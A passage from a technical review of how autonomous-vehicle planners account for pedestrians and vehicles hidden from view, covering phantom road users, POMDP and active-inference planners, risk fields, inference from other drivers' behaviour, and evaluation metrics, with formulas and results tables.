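The proof holds only for road users who keep to the assumed limits. When Koschi and Althoff's software detected that an observed road user had exceeded a limit, it raised the limit for that road user. On the drives around Munich, it had to raise the speed limit in 5.8% of its 15,650 predictions for pedestrians, and the acceleration limit in 6.9%. For motor vehicles, it had to raise the acceleration limit in 0.03% of cases and the allowance for speeding in 0.21%. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations to noisy measurements or gaps in the car's model of its surroundings, but some pedestrians did move faster than the assumed limit of 2 m/s (7.2 km/h). The running child in Mobileye's example would also exceed it, at 10 km/h. The software cannot make this correction for someone the car has never seen, so a phantom keeps its default limit.

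The proof also assumes that the car detects everyone in the visible area. If the software overlooks a cyclist in plain view, the planner treats that space as empty. If the planner uses memory, the mistake can persist after the cyclist disappears behind a truck, because the planner has already ruled out the cyclist's position and may have no phantom left to represent them.

The map must also be accurate, because the planner uses it to decide where phantoms can come from. In 31% of the predictions for cyclists around Munich, the software had to drop its assumption that the cyclist would stay in mapped lanes. In one case, the map had no lane for a cyclist beside the car and the software had no information about who had right of way, so the planner found no safe path. That error made the car too cautious, but a side road missing from the map would make it not cautious enough, because the planner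 would place no phantom there.

Koschi and Althoff acknowledge that some people will object to assuming any limit on what other road users might do. They argue that a guarantee under assumptions drawn from traffic law is better than no guarantee. This argument is fair for vehicles, which mostly keep to such limits, but less convincing when applied to children.

### Why pedestrians are harder than cars

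Lanes greatly limit where a phantom vehicle could go. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s, Orzechowski and colleagues' phantom vehicle could cover about 35 m within the planning horizon of 2.25 s, but only along its lane and in one direction. A phantom pedestrian at 2 m/s covers less than 5 m in that time but could move in any direction, so the planner cannot use lane markings to rule it out. A street may also have dozens of gaps between parked cars where a pedestrian could emerge, but only one or two junctions where a vehicle could.

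Park and colleagues write that pedestrians "can be anywhere", so their method has no lanes to start from. It works backwards from the car's route and marks every hidden point from which a pedestrian could reach it in time. Beside a row of parked cars, this produces a continuous strip of possible pedestrians along the road. Park and colleagues ignore those beyond a certain distance to keep the strip manageable.

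Koschi and Althoff instead place phantom pedestrians where the edge of the car's view crosses areas mapped as walkable, such as pavements and crossings. Developers can add other areas, such as car parks. The basic version assumes that pedestrians will not step into the road where vehicles have priority, though the researchers describe an extension for people who do. A child who runs out between parked cars breaks that assumption, so a planner using the basic version could pass its safety check and still hit the child.

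Memory also works less well for pedestrians than for vehicles. A vehicle can enter a hidden stretch of lane only at its ends, but a person can also come out of a building or a parked car. The girl in Santa Monica got out through a rear door. Koschi and Althoff let developers mark doors as extra places where pedestrians can appear, but in a school drop-off queue every car has several doors to mark.

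If a developer leaves out some of these places, the guarantee does not cover people who come from them. Reachable sets do not help the developer choose which places to include, because they are based on where a pedestrian could be and how fast they could move, not on how likely anyone is to be there.

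## Weighing probabilities of hidden pedestrians while driving

Some planners estimate how likely it is that someone is hidden in a particular place, and revise the estimate as the car moves and sees more. Many use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden.

### The parts of a POMDP

| Part | Meaning | Example: passing a parked van |
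|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that matters to the decision | The car's position and speed; whether a pedestrian is behind the van, and where |
| Actions | What the car can do | Speed up, hold its speed or brake |
| Transition model | How likely each next state is after an action | The pedestrian may stay put or step out |
| Observations | What the sensors report | A detection, or none |
| Observation model | How likely each observation is in each state | A pedestrian behind the van produces no detection |
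| Rewards | A score for each state and action | A large penalty for a collision, small ones for delay and hard braking |

Because the car cannot observe the whole state, it plans from a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

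The expected-harm rule described earlier weighs the benefits and drawbacks of slowing down at a single moment. A POMDP planner also considers what the car will detect next. For example, it may make the car creep forward because, a metre farther on, the car will either detect someone and stop or find the gap empty and speed up.

### How an empty gap lowers the belief

After an action a and an observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

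b′(s′) = η · Z(o | s′, a) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over all previous states s. The transition model T predicts how the situation has changed, the observation model Z weights each possibility by how well it fits the sensor readings, and η scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a car approaches a gap between two parked vans with a belief of 4% that a pedestrian is standing in it, equally likely at any point. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that nobody enters or leaves the gap and that the sensors detect everyone in clear view. While the whole gap is out of sight, an empty reading is certain whether or not anyone is there, so the belief stays at 4%. Once half the gap is in view, a pedestrian in it would still be out of sight with a probability of 0.5. If the car sees nobody, the belief falls to

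0.04 · 0.5 / (0.04 · 0.5 + 0.96 · 1) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. With nine tenths of the gap in view and still nobody there, it is about 0.4%. On a real street, people can walk into the gap from the pavement, so the transition model should raise the belief slightly between one look and the next.

*Navigation under uncertainty* (2024) demonstrates this on traffic recorded by Waymo's cars. The model starts by allowing up to two pedestrians in each blocked area. As the car passes a row of parked vehicles and detects nobody, the areas that could contain a pedestrian shrink, and most disappear. The paper shows only a few selected scenes, so it gives no error rate.

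### The Munich planner and its predecessors

*Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner* (Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2021) presents a planner for streets with crosswalks and bus stops. The researchers, from the Technical University of Munich and the car-parts supplier ZF, developed it with driverless shuttle buses in mind.

Researchers had already used POMDPs for hidden road users. In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018), a simpler planner that did not account for hidden pedestrians slowed down to steer around an obstacle at a crosswalk, then sped up again and narrowly missed a pedestrian behind it. The paper's POMDP planner adjusted its speed using probabilities for what the hidden area might contain.

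Also in 2018, Bouton and colleagues applied a POMDP to a crosswalk and a T-junction with blocked views. They calculated the policy in advance and treated each road user separately, which kept the number of combinations manageable. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019), which Bouton co-wrote, combined a POMDP planner with automatic emergency braking so the car could drive less cautiously.

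Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy calculated in advance is hard to use on busy streets because it has to cover every road layout and traffic rule. Hubmann and colleagues (2019) avoided this by planning during the drive and considering only futures that could follow from the current belief. They also used traffic density to estimate how likely a phantom vehicle was to appear. Their planner handled only vehicles at intersections without traffic lights. The Munich planner extends the approach to pedestrians.

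### How place changes the chance of a phantom

The Munich planner searches the map along the route for hidden crosswalks, bus stops and lanes with right of way. It places phantom road users at the edges of the car's view in these places. Phantom vehicles follow the lanes, and phantom pedestrians walk straight across the road at 1.25 m/s.

The probability that a phantom comes out has two parts:

P = min(P_env + P_FoV, 1)

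The first part depends on the place:

P_env = max(K_env · (D_s − d)/D_s, 0)

K_env is the starting probability for that kind of place, and is higher at a crosswalk, bus stop or school than on an ordinary stretch of road. The distance from the phantom to the crosswalk or other risky place is d, and the place has no effect beyond a distance D_s. The second part, P_FoV, depends on how much of the phantom's path comes into view in the next step. If the car will see u more metres of the path, and one person is expected in every L metres, P_FoV is u/L, up to a maximum of 1.

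With invented values of 0.3 for K_env, 20 m for D_s and 10 m for L, a phantom 5 m from a crosswalk has a P_env of 22.5%. If the car is about to see one more metre of its path, the total is 32.5%, compared with 10% for a phantom 25 m from the crosswalk.

The planner uses these probabilities to simulate many possible futures, each covering the next ten seconds in ten steps. At each step, it randomly selects whether the phantom comes out or stays at the edge of the view. It scores the car's possible actions across these futures, carries out the best one and plans again half a second later.

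This randomness keeps the car from getting stuck. If a phantom always steps out, as under the worst-case assumption, every simulated attempt to pass a crosswalk that is largely hidden from view meets a pedestrian, and the car waits indefinitely. If the phantom stays hidden in some simulated futures, creeping forward can score better than waiting. As the car creeps forward, its sensors cover more of the crosswalk, and the planner can base its next decision on what they detect.

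However, the numbers are not realistic forecasts. The penalty for hitting a phantom is 10,000 points, while the penalty for braking at 1.5 m/s² is 675 points per step. A step of braking is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of hitting a phantom by almost 7 percentage points, even before counting the lost speed. In the earlier example, the expected-harm rule justified slowing down at a chance of 1 in 100,000. With true frequencies that low, this planner would hardly ever slow down for an empty-looking crosswalk.

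The probabilities also build up over a plan, so a 10% chance at each of ten steps becomes a 65% chance that the phantom comes out at some point. K_env therefore effectively sets how cautious the car should be. The paper gives no values for K_env, D_s or L.

### What the Munich tests found

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the planner in a simulator. The first was given the position of every road user, the second used the appearance probabilities, and the third assumed that phantoms always came out at the highest allowed speed. The simulated road users followed fixed scripts and did not try to avoid the car.

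| Scene | Hidden road users | With appearance probabilities | With the worst-case assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk behind a parked vehicle | Two pedestrians, at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s | Crept up, stopped 20 s into the run and let them cross | Slowed in a similar way, then never moved on |
| Leaving a bus stop | A pedestrian at 0.8 m/s in front of a bus | Avoided the pedestrian and continued slowly | Never moved on |
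| Left turn with a truck blocking the view | A vehicle at 6 m/s | Crept forward for about 3 s, let the vehicle pass and turned | Drove more cautiously |

At the crosswalk, the car anticipated the pedestrians, slowing down before they came into view. It could hardly have waited until they were visible, because the planner could brake at no more than 1.5 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 8 m/s (29 km/h) takes 21 m.

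The published results are speed curves for single runs, without collision rates. Every scene included a hidden road user, so the tests do not show how much time the car would lose at an empty crosswalk. The results support the claim about deadlock better than any claim about safety. Zhang and Fisac point out that POMDP planners can be less cautious than worst-case planners but do not guarantee safety.

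### An active inference planner

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) presents a more recent planner, which has been through far more test runs. The planner is based on active inference, the theory behind Waymo's model of human drivers, but unlike that model, it is meant to drive a car. It builds on *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023), which models a driver passing a double-parked vehicle that may hide a pedestrian.

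The planner represents its belief with 100 particles, each a complete guess about whether there is a pedestrian, where that person started and where they are now. Within each guess, a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, tracks the uncertainty in position and speed. Each new observation shifts weight toward the particles that fit it. If the particles that include a pedestrian hold 80% of the total weight, the planner's estimated probability that someone is there is 80%.

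An ordinary particle filter can wrongly rule out a hidden pedestrian. The simulated pedestrian in each particle soon walks out from behind the obstacle. If the car's sensors then detect nobody, the filter discards the particle, even though a real pedestrian could still be waiting out of sight. In one example, the estimated probability of a hidden pedestrian fell to zero while the view was still blocked. The car sped up, first detected the pedestrian after about 4.2 s, and hit them.

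Chen and colleagues prevent this with a "conditional reset". While a particle's pedestrian and the pedestrian's starting point are both out of sight, the planner returns the pedestrian to that point at every step. The belief that a pedestrian is hidden there then falls only when the car can see the hiding place. With the reset, the car in the example slowed down in time.

The reset also discards some evidence. If a bus has been standing for half a minute and nobody has crossed in front of it, someone is less likely to be about to cross. This doesn't matter in the simulation, because pedestrians there start moving only when the car comes within 10 to 25 m, but real pedestrians don't wait for a particular car to approach before they set off.

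The other addition, "hypothesis injection", affects only planning and leaves the stored belief unchanged. The planner makes the pedestrians in some particles suddenly rush forward, turn back or freeze, and scores its possible paths against these movements as well as the normal ones. It also favours paths that are likely to improve the view.

### Collision rates with a hidden pedestrian

In the simulation, the car starts at 36 km/h, 25 m before a bus-sized obstacle. The pedestrian starts out of sight near the obstacle's far end and behaves in one of five ways: hesitating, speeding up suddenly, turning back, stopping in the road, or rushing out when the car is 10 to 15 m away. Chen and colleagues ran each planner 600 times.

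| Planner | Collision rate | Average time for successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive: responds only to visible pedestrians | 82.2% | 6.5 s |
| Rule-based: also slows to a fixed low speed near the obstacle | 41.3% | 7.8 s |
| Reinforcement learning: learned by trial and error | 27.5% | 4.2 s |
| Active inference | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

The first two rows use the same planner, so the difference between them directly measures how much anticipation helps in this scene. Adding a fixed rule to slow down halved the collisions, but the car still crashed in 86.7% of the runs in which the pedestrian rushed out.

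The reinforcement-learning planner never crashed when the pedestrian rushed out. But it took less than half as long as the active inference planner, and followed almost the same path whenever the pedestrian appeared. Chen and colleagues suggest it had mainly learned to get past the obstacle quickly. A test that counted only collisions in these runs would give a perfect score to a car that hurried past a blocked view.

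Hypothesis injection accounts for part of the active inference planner's result. The collision rate was 9.5% without it, 5.3% with unusual movements in 30% of the particles (the setting used in the table), and 2.3% with 80%, although successful runs then took 9.1 s. More injection did not always help. When the pedestrian turned back, the collision rate was 21.7% without injection, 7.5% at the 30% setting, and 9.2% at the 80% setting.

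### When the starting belief is wrong

The planner in the table began each run with an 80% belief that a pedestrian was present. Chen and colleagues also tried lower values:

| Starting belief | Collision rate, all behaviours | Collision rate, pedestrian rushes out | Average time for successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% | 100% | 6.4 s |
| 20% | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 s |
| 40% | 12.0% | 10.8% | 7.8 s |
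| 80% | 5.3% | 0% | 8.7 s |

When the planner started with zero belief that a person was there, it did little better than the reactive planner. Under Bayes' rule, a belief of zero can never rise, whatever the sensors detect, so a planner should always allow some chance that a person is there.

This comparison favours high beliefs because every run included a pedestrian. On a real street, 80% would nearly always greatly overestimate the chance of a pedestrian stepping out, but it could still be a sensible setting. If someone were about to step out on 1 in 1,000 such approaches, raising the starting belief from 20% to 80% would prevent about 240 collisions per million approaches and add about 1.5 s to each approach. That is roughly an hour and three quarters of delay per collision prevented. The true delay might differ, because these times come from runs with a pedestrian present.

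It would be clearer to enter the real probability that a pedestrian is hidden from view and set the collision penalty high enough to make the car cautious. If developers inflate the probability instead, they can no longer check it against how often pedestrians are actually there.

### Risk fields

A planner can also account for hidden people by using a risk field instead of simulating a tree of possible futures. The field assigns each point on the road a number for how undesirable it is to drive there, and the planner balances that number against progress.

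The planner that van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023) describe in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* divides the surroundings into cells. It uses reachable sets to mark those where a hidden road user could be, now or in the next four seconds. It then spreads risk around each marked cell with a bell-shaped function, the "risk kernel":

k(x, y) = A · e^(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

Here x and y are distances from the cell, A is the height of the bump and σ is its width. For cells that may contain a hidden road user, A is 110 and σ is 0.2 m, compared with 1,300 and 0.36 m for visible road users. The planner adds up the bumps and chooses a path that keeps the total risk low while making progress. The lower height gives possible hidden road users less weight than visible ones, as a probability might, but the method does not estimate how likely anyone is to be there.

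In one simulated scene, a pedestrian walked out between two parked cars. With a planner that accounted for risk from hidden areas, the car had cut its speed by 65% by the time the pedestrian came into view 6.5 m away, and it then stopped. When the same planner ignored that risk, the car was still at its original speed when it detected the pedestrian at 5 m, and it swerved and missed by 0.3 m. In another scene, the car hit a motorcycle hidden by a truck when the planner ignored the risk, whereas with the full planner it had already stopped.

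These were easy conditions. The car could go no faster than 18 km/h, the researchers had specified in the planner which gap a pedestrian could come from, and the planner's assumed top speed for pedestrians, 0.84 m/s, was exactly the speed of the pedestrian in the test.

### DRIFT and recorded traffic

In DRIFT, a method from the University of Hong Kong, risk moves and fades according to an equation like those for smoke in moving air. Wang, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, write it as

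∂R/∂t = ∇·(D∇R) − ∇·(vR) + Q − λR

The first term on the right spreads the risk R outwards, to represent uncertainty about position. The second carries it along with the traffic at velocity v. Q adds new risk around visible vehicles, where lanes merge, and in areas that a large vehicle hides. The last term makes old risk fade at a rate λ. Risk fades more slowly while the hidden area grows and faster while it shrinks, so when a view opens up, the risk there soon disappears. The effect is similar to lowering the probability of a hidden pedestrian after looking into a gap and finding it empty.

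To find occlusions in real traffic, the researchers used drone recordings of German motorway ramps, roundabouts and intersections. They treated a recorded vehicle as the ego vehicle and marked every frame in which a truck or trailer was less than 90 m ahead and within 18 m to either side. They joined consecutive marked frames into episodes and added two seconds at each end. For each episode, they calculated which areas the truck or trailer would have hidden from the ego vehicle.

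This makes it easy to find many blocked views in ordinary traffic, but a truck can block the view without anyone being behind it. Episodes with nobody hidden could be used to count false alarms, though none of DRIFT's measures counts them.

After a hidden area formed, DRIFT's risk estimate took 0.31 s to reach the warning threshold, compared with 0.65 s for RiskNet, the best of the other methods. Blocked views raised the number of near-collisions by 1.4% with DRIFT and 3.5% with RiskNet. DRIFT also gave warnings an average of 0.62 s before a hazardous event, compared with 0.36 s for RiskNet. The paper measures this warning time back from the event, not from the moment a road user came into view, so some warnings may have been reactions to road users who were already visible. The paper's main example of an occlusion is a vehicle hidden in a merging lane, so the results provide little evidence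 about pedestrians.

### Where the probabilities come from

The Munich planner's developers set K_env by hand, and DRIFT's formula includes a probability of emergence that the paper does not explain how to obtain. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, calculate the probability from the scene:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·z))

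The list z contains the densities of parked cars and visible pedestrians, and the distances to the nearest crosswalk, parked car and visible pedestrian. The weights w set how much each cue counts, but Koç and colleagues chose them by rule of thumb.

In 1,000 simulated drives along moderately crowded streets, the car that weighed the probabilities of hidden pedestrians finished 986 successfully. A car that ignored hidden pedestrians finished 652 at 30 km/h and 916 at a constant 20 km/h. Driving more slowly everywhere therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement without weighing any probabilities, although the slower car spent almost three times as long in emergency braking.

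Recorded traffic could replace some of the guesses about where pedestrians may be hidden. For *Pedestrian Behavior Maps for Safety Advisories* (2023), Greer, Desai and colleagues drove repeatedly around La Jolla in San Diego and collected 10,000 ten-second clips. Their system, CHAMP, stores how many pedestrians were visible from each position of the car, and warns a driver who later approaches a place where people often appear. It can warn about people who are hidden by darkness or a parked vehicle on that trip.

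To turn CHAMP's counts into appearance probabilities, a developer would still have to divide the number of people who stepped into the road by the number of times a car passed. The current version also combines counts from all hours of the day.

In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to predict risk from a road map and the car's field of view. Encounters with hidden vehicles are rare in recordings, so the team generates extra ones and steers the hidden vehicles towards other traffic. This teaches the network where a dangerous encounter could happen, but not how often such encounters occur.

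Neither the Munich researchers nor Koç and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report checking their probabilities against how often people really step out.

### How realistic the simulated pedestrians are

The tests also depend on how fast the simulated pedestrians move. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a more recent simulation study, uses a range of speeds up to 10 km/h, the speed of the running child in Mobileye's example.

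| Simulation | Pedestrian speeds |
|---|---|
| van der Ploeg and colleagues | 0.84 m/s |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.8 to 1.5 m/s |
| Koç and colleagues | Average 1.5 m/s, standard deviation 0.6 m/s |
| *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* | 1.27 to 2.80 m/s |
| Chen and colleagues | Top speeds of 4 to 8 m/s |

Koç and colleagues based their speeds on measurements of real pedestrians, but those people were walking in two-way streams. Under their distribution, fewer than 1 in 50 pedestrians would move as fast as the running child. In the active inference tests, pedestrians' top speeds range from that of the fastest jogger in the review accompanying the IEEE standard to 29 km/h. A planner that copes with such pedestrians has passed a hard test, but its 5.3% collision rate is not an estimate of how often it would collide on a real street.

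Many real pedestrians would also look before stepping out from behind a bus, see the car and wait. The Munich pedestrians keep walking whatever the car does, and those in the active inference tests start walking because the car is close. To estimate realistic probabilities, developers need recordings that show how often people step out without looking, and how many stop or turn back when they notice the car.

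## Inferring hidden road users from how others drive

Developers of most probabilistic planners choose by hand the initial probability that a pedestrian is hidden from view. Other drivers' behavior can provide better evidence because they see the street from different positions. A driver who stops for no visible reason has probably noticed someone. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017) proposed in *People as Sensors* that self-driving cars should treat other drivers' actions as additional sensor readings. Researchers still use the title for this idea.

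### From a driver's action to a map

The method starts from an occupancy grid, a map that divides the surroundings into cells and gives each cell a probability that something is in it. The car's own sensors settle the cells they can see. For a hidden cell m, the car uses the action a of the nearest driver in front:

P(m occupied | a) = P(a | m occupied) · P(m occupied) / P(a)

This is Bayes' rule, which POMDP planners also use to update their beliefs. The new term is P(a | m occupied), how often drivers act this way when something is in that cell.

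Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive a simulator for about an hour each, which gave 1,440 short approaches to a crosswalk. In half of them, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and then crossed boldly, waited for the car to slow down, or stood at the roadside. The researchers described each moment by the car's distance from the crosswalk and its speed and acceleration over the previous half second. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into ten typical actions, and the researchers counted how often each action occurred when a pedestrian was in each cell of the map. The maps built using these counts matched the true scene better than those from a standard mapping method.

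Unlike many tests of hidden pedestrians, this one included plenty of approaches without a pedestrian. But the researchers asked the drivers to hold a steady 10 to 15 mph (16 to 24 km/h) if they could, so they had little reason to slow down except for a pedestrian. On a real street, a driver may also slow down to turn, park or read a house number.

### When a driver slows for another reason

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is on a crosswalk, and that 20% of drivers turn into a side street just beyond it. Drivers slow down 90% of the time if there is a pedestrian or they are turning, and 2% of the time otherwise. If the car in front slows down, the chance of a pedestrian rises from 1% to only about 4%, because a turn is a much more common explanation. If the self-driving car knows that the driver is going straight on, the same slowing raises the chance to about 31%.

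A program that ignores hidden objects may conclude that a driver who has stopped for a hidden pedestrian is about to turn. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hanna, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that infers the driver's goal and the hidden object together. It looks for combinations of the two that would make the observed driving sensible, and gives each a probability. In several of the paper's scenarios, a car using this joint inference drove safely where other methods led to collisions.

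### The Stanford driver sensor model

Even when the driver's goal is clear, one action can fit several arrangements of hidden road users. A driver at a steady speed may be on an empty road or in flowing traffic. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that represents these possibilities separately and combines evidence from several drivers, whereas the 2017 method used only one.

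The model takes as input one second of a visible driver's motion, recorded ten times a second as position, heading, velocity and acceleration. It receives no images or road map.

From this input, a neural network estimates what is in the 20 by 30 m area ahead of that driver, as a grid of 1 m cells. The network is a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns a limited set of typical outputs, here 100 grids, and the probability of each one for a given input. During training it also receives the true grid, so that it can link grids to motions, but in use it receives only the motion. For a driver who is braking, the two most likely grids both show something ahead. For one driver at a steady speed, the model gave almost equal probabilities to a grid with an open lane and a grid with traffic ahead. Averaging those two grids would show the lane as half occupied, which matches neither situation.

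The final step merges the grids from all visible drivers into the ego vehicle's own map, which covers 70 by 60 m. It changes only the cells that the car's sensors cannot see. The merging uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. If a driver's grid gives a cell a probability p of being occupied, the method divides that evidence into three parts:

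occupied: 0.95·p  free: 0.95·(1 − p)  unknown: 0.05

To combine two drivers' grids, the method multiplies their values for each cell, discards contradictory pairs (occupied in one grid, free in the other) and rescales the rest. If both grids give a cell a 70% chance of being occupied, the combined figure is about 82%. If one gives 70% and the other 30%, it is 50%. The whole calculation runs 56 times a second on average, which is fast enough for driving.

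In one example, the ego vehicle is waiting behind another car to turn left and cannot see the oncoming traffic. Four visible drivers have stopped, and the merged map correctly shows a vehicle in the hidden area. However, the merging rule treats the four stops as independent evidence. Drivers in a queue often stop only because the car in front has stopped, so if the first driver had stopped to let out a passenger, the others would have strengthened the false inference that a vehicle was hidden there.

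### Results at one intersection

Itkina and colleagues trained and tested the model on overhead recordings of traffic at a single intersection without signals. The recordings show what was actually in the areas hidden from each car. The researchers treated some of the recorded vehicles as ego vehicles and calculated what each could have seen. The test covered 578 ego vehicles that were not in the training data but came from the same intersection, so it does not show how well the model would work elsewhere.

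They compared it with the 2017 clustering method, extended to handle several drivers, and with a variant that allows more than one possible grid. They counted a cell as occupied if its estimated probability of being occupied was above 60%, free if it was below 40%, and unknown if it was in between.

| Method | Occupied cells correct | Free cells correct | All cells correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 clustering method | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
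| Variant with several possible grids | 83.8% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Driver sensor model | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Driver sensor model, plain averaging instead of Dempster–Shafer | 69.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% |

After merging, the new model had the best overall accuracy but identified far fewer of the occupied cells than the older methods. Before merging, for the area directly ahead of a single driver, it correctly identified about 62% of occupied cells, against 51% for the clustering method, and it also did better on free cells. Itkina and colleagues explain that many of the cells hidden from the ego vehicle lie to the side of the visible drivers, where the older methods tend to predict "occupied". That bias might be preferable for a planner designed to avoid hitting people. Plain averaging did about as well as the more elaborate Dempster–Shafer rule for merging.

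The last column is almost identical to the column for free cells, which means only about 1% to 2% of the scored cells were occupied. A program that labelled every hidden cell as free would have been right about 98% of the time, more often than any method in the table.

### A better score for rare events

*Don't double it* (Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different measure for this task, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It uses all four possible outcomes: true positives (TP, road users found), false negatives (FN, road users missed), false positives (FP, false alarms) and true negatives (TN, empty places correctly called empty).

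MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect model scores 1, random guessing scores 0, and a model that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose that 1,000 hidden points contain 10 road users, and that three invented models label the points:

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every point empty | 0 | 10 | 0 | 990 | 99.0% | 0% | – | 0 |
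| Raises many alarms | 9 | 1 | 91 | 899 | 90.8% | 90% | 9% | 0.27 |
| Raises few alarms | 6 | 4 | 6 | 984 | 99.0% | 60% | 50% | 0.54 |

Accuracy cannot tell the useless model from the one that raises few alarms. MCC can. (For the useless model the formula gives zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.)

A model with a higher MCC is not necessarily safer. The model that raises many alarms has half the MCC of the one that raises few, but it misses one road user instead of four. It also raises 85 more false alarms, or about 28 for each extra road user it finds. Under the expected-harm rule, it is the better model if overlooking a road user is more than about 28 times as bad as slowing down for nobody, which it surely is.

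MCC also depends on how rare road users are. If half of the 1,000 points were occupied, the second model would score 0.81 instead of 0.27 with the same recall and the same rate of false alarms on empty points. MCC values are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same data.

### Scene Informer and its duplicates

The driver sensor model considers each driver separately and ignores the road layout. Scene Informer, a Stanford model from 2023, processes all visible road users and the lanes together. It places anchor points 1.5 m apart across the hidden areas and treats each as a possible road user. For each point, it predicts the probability that a road user is there and several paths they might take. A planner needs the paths as well as the positions, because a hidden car driving away matters much less than one about to pull out.

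Rothenhäusler and colleagues, from the University of Freiburg and Bosch, found that Scene Informer often predicts the same hidden road user many times. They attribute this to how the model is trained. Nearly all anchor points are empty, so the training penalty gives an occupied point 50 times the weight of an empty one to keep the model from succeeding by calling everything empty. The training also requires an exact match, so a model that marks the point next to a hidden car is penalized heavily for missing the car and again for a false alarm.

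A short calculation shows what this encourages. If the true chance that a point is occupied is p, the output q that minimises the weighted penalty is

q = 50p / (50p + 1 − p)

Suppose the evidence shows that one hidden car is at one of nine neighbouring points, each equally likely. The true chance at each point is 11%, but the output that minimises this penalty is 86% at all nine. Any point with a true chance above about 2% gets an output above 50%. If a planner treated these outputs as probabilities, they would add up to almost eight cars instead of one, each with several possible paths. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues set Scene Informer to find most hidden road users while correctly marking most empty points as empty, its precision was 1.84%, meaning that about one in 54 of the points it marked as occupied was actually occupied.

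### One prediction for each road user

Their own model, MatchInformer, removes duplicates during training with Hungarian matching, a standard method for pairing the members of two groups at the lowest total cost. Before calculating the penalty, the program pairs each real hidden road user with exactly one anchor point. The cost of a pairing is

cost = λ_pos · distance − λ_class · probability of the correct class

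where the two λ values set how much position and class count. Suppose a hidden car stands exactly on point A, to which the model gives a 20% probability, while point B, 1.5 m away, has 90%. With λ_pos at 1 per metre and λ_class at 3, A costs −0.6 and B costs −1.2, so the program pairs the car with B. The model gets credit for a near miss and pays a small penalty for the 1.5 m. All the other points, including A, count as empty, so a second alarm for the same car now raises the penalty.

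Scene Informer predicts only whether a point is occupied, while MatchInformer gives separate probabilities for a car, a pedestrian, a bicycle and an empty point. Knowing the class could help a planner, because a pedestrian can step out through a gap too narrow for a car, and a car can arrive much faster. But Rothenhäusler and colleagues publish no separate results for the three classes, and a model that found hidden cars but missed most pedestrians could still get a fairly good combined score.

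They tested both models on recordings from Waymo's cars, after retraining Scene Informer with its published code. The table gives the MCC for hidden areas in the hardest setting, where every nearby road user blocks the view. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within the stated distance of a real road user.

| Model | Exact point | Within 2 m | Within 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Informer | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
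| MatchInformer | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| MatchInformer without path prediction | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

MatchInformer did better than Scene Informer at every distance, although it is less than a quarter of the size. Its scores are still low. When almost every point is empty, MCC is close to the square root of precision times recall. A score of 0.28 could therefore mean that both are about 28%, or that the model finds 90% of hidden road users but only 9% of its alarms are correct. These two possibilities would suit very different planners, and the published results do not show which is true.

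In the same setting, the average error in the predicted paths of hidden road users also fell, from 0.98 m to 0.88 m, and the error at the end of the four-second forecast fell from 1.60 m to 1.31 m. These figures use whichever predicted path came closest to the real one. Most of the gain came from predicting a road user's heading separately from its movement, since a version without that step had errors of 0.97 m and 1.51 m. However, in a scene with no visible oncoming traffic, MatchInformer predicted that hidden vehicles in the oncoming lane were facing the wrong way.

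The scores also combine results for two kinds of hidden vehicle. Some had been in view during the previous second, so a model could find them by extrapolating their earlier movement. Others had never been visible, as is usually the case with a child behind a parked van, and these are harder to find. In one of the two scenes that Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate, both models located the vehicle they had observed earlier and missed the one they had not observed.

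### Whether the predictions improve driving

The tests of the driver sensor model, Scene Informer and MatchInformer were all open-loop, so they cannot show whether a car using these models would slow down before someone emerged. Christianos, Karkus and colleagues (2022) connected a model of this kind to a planner in *Planning with Occluded Traffic Agents using Bi-Level Variational Occlusion Models*. Their model, BiVO, uses a version of the Stanford driver sensor model to produce an occupancy grid. A second network then uses the grid and the road layout to generate up to 1,000 paths that hidden road users might take. The planner penalizes each path it could drive for the risk from these hidden road users, weighted by an assumed probability that anyone is hidden at all.

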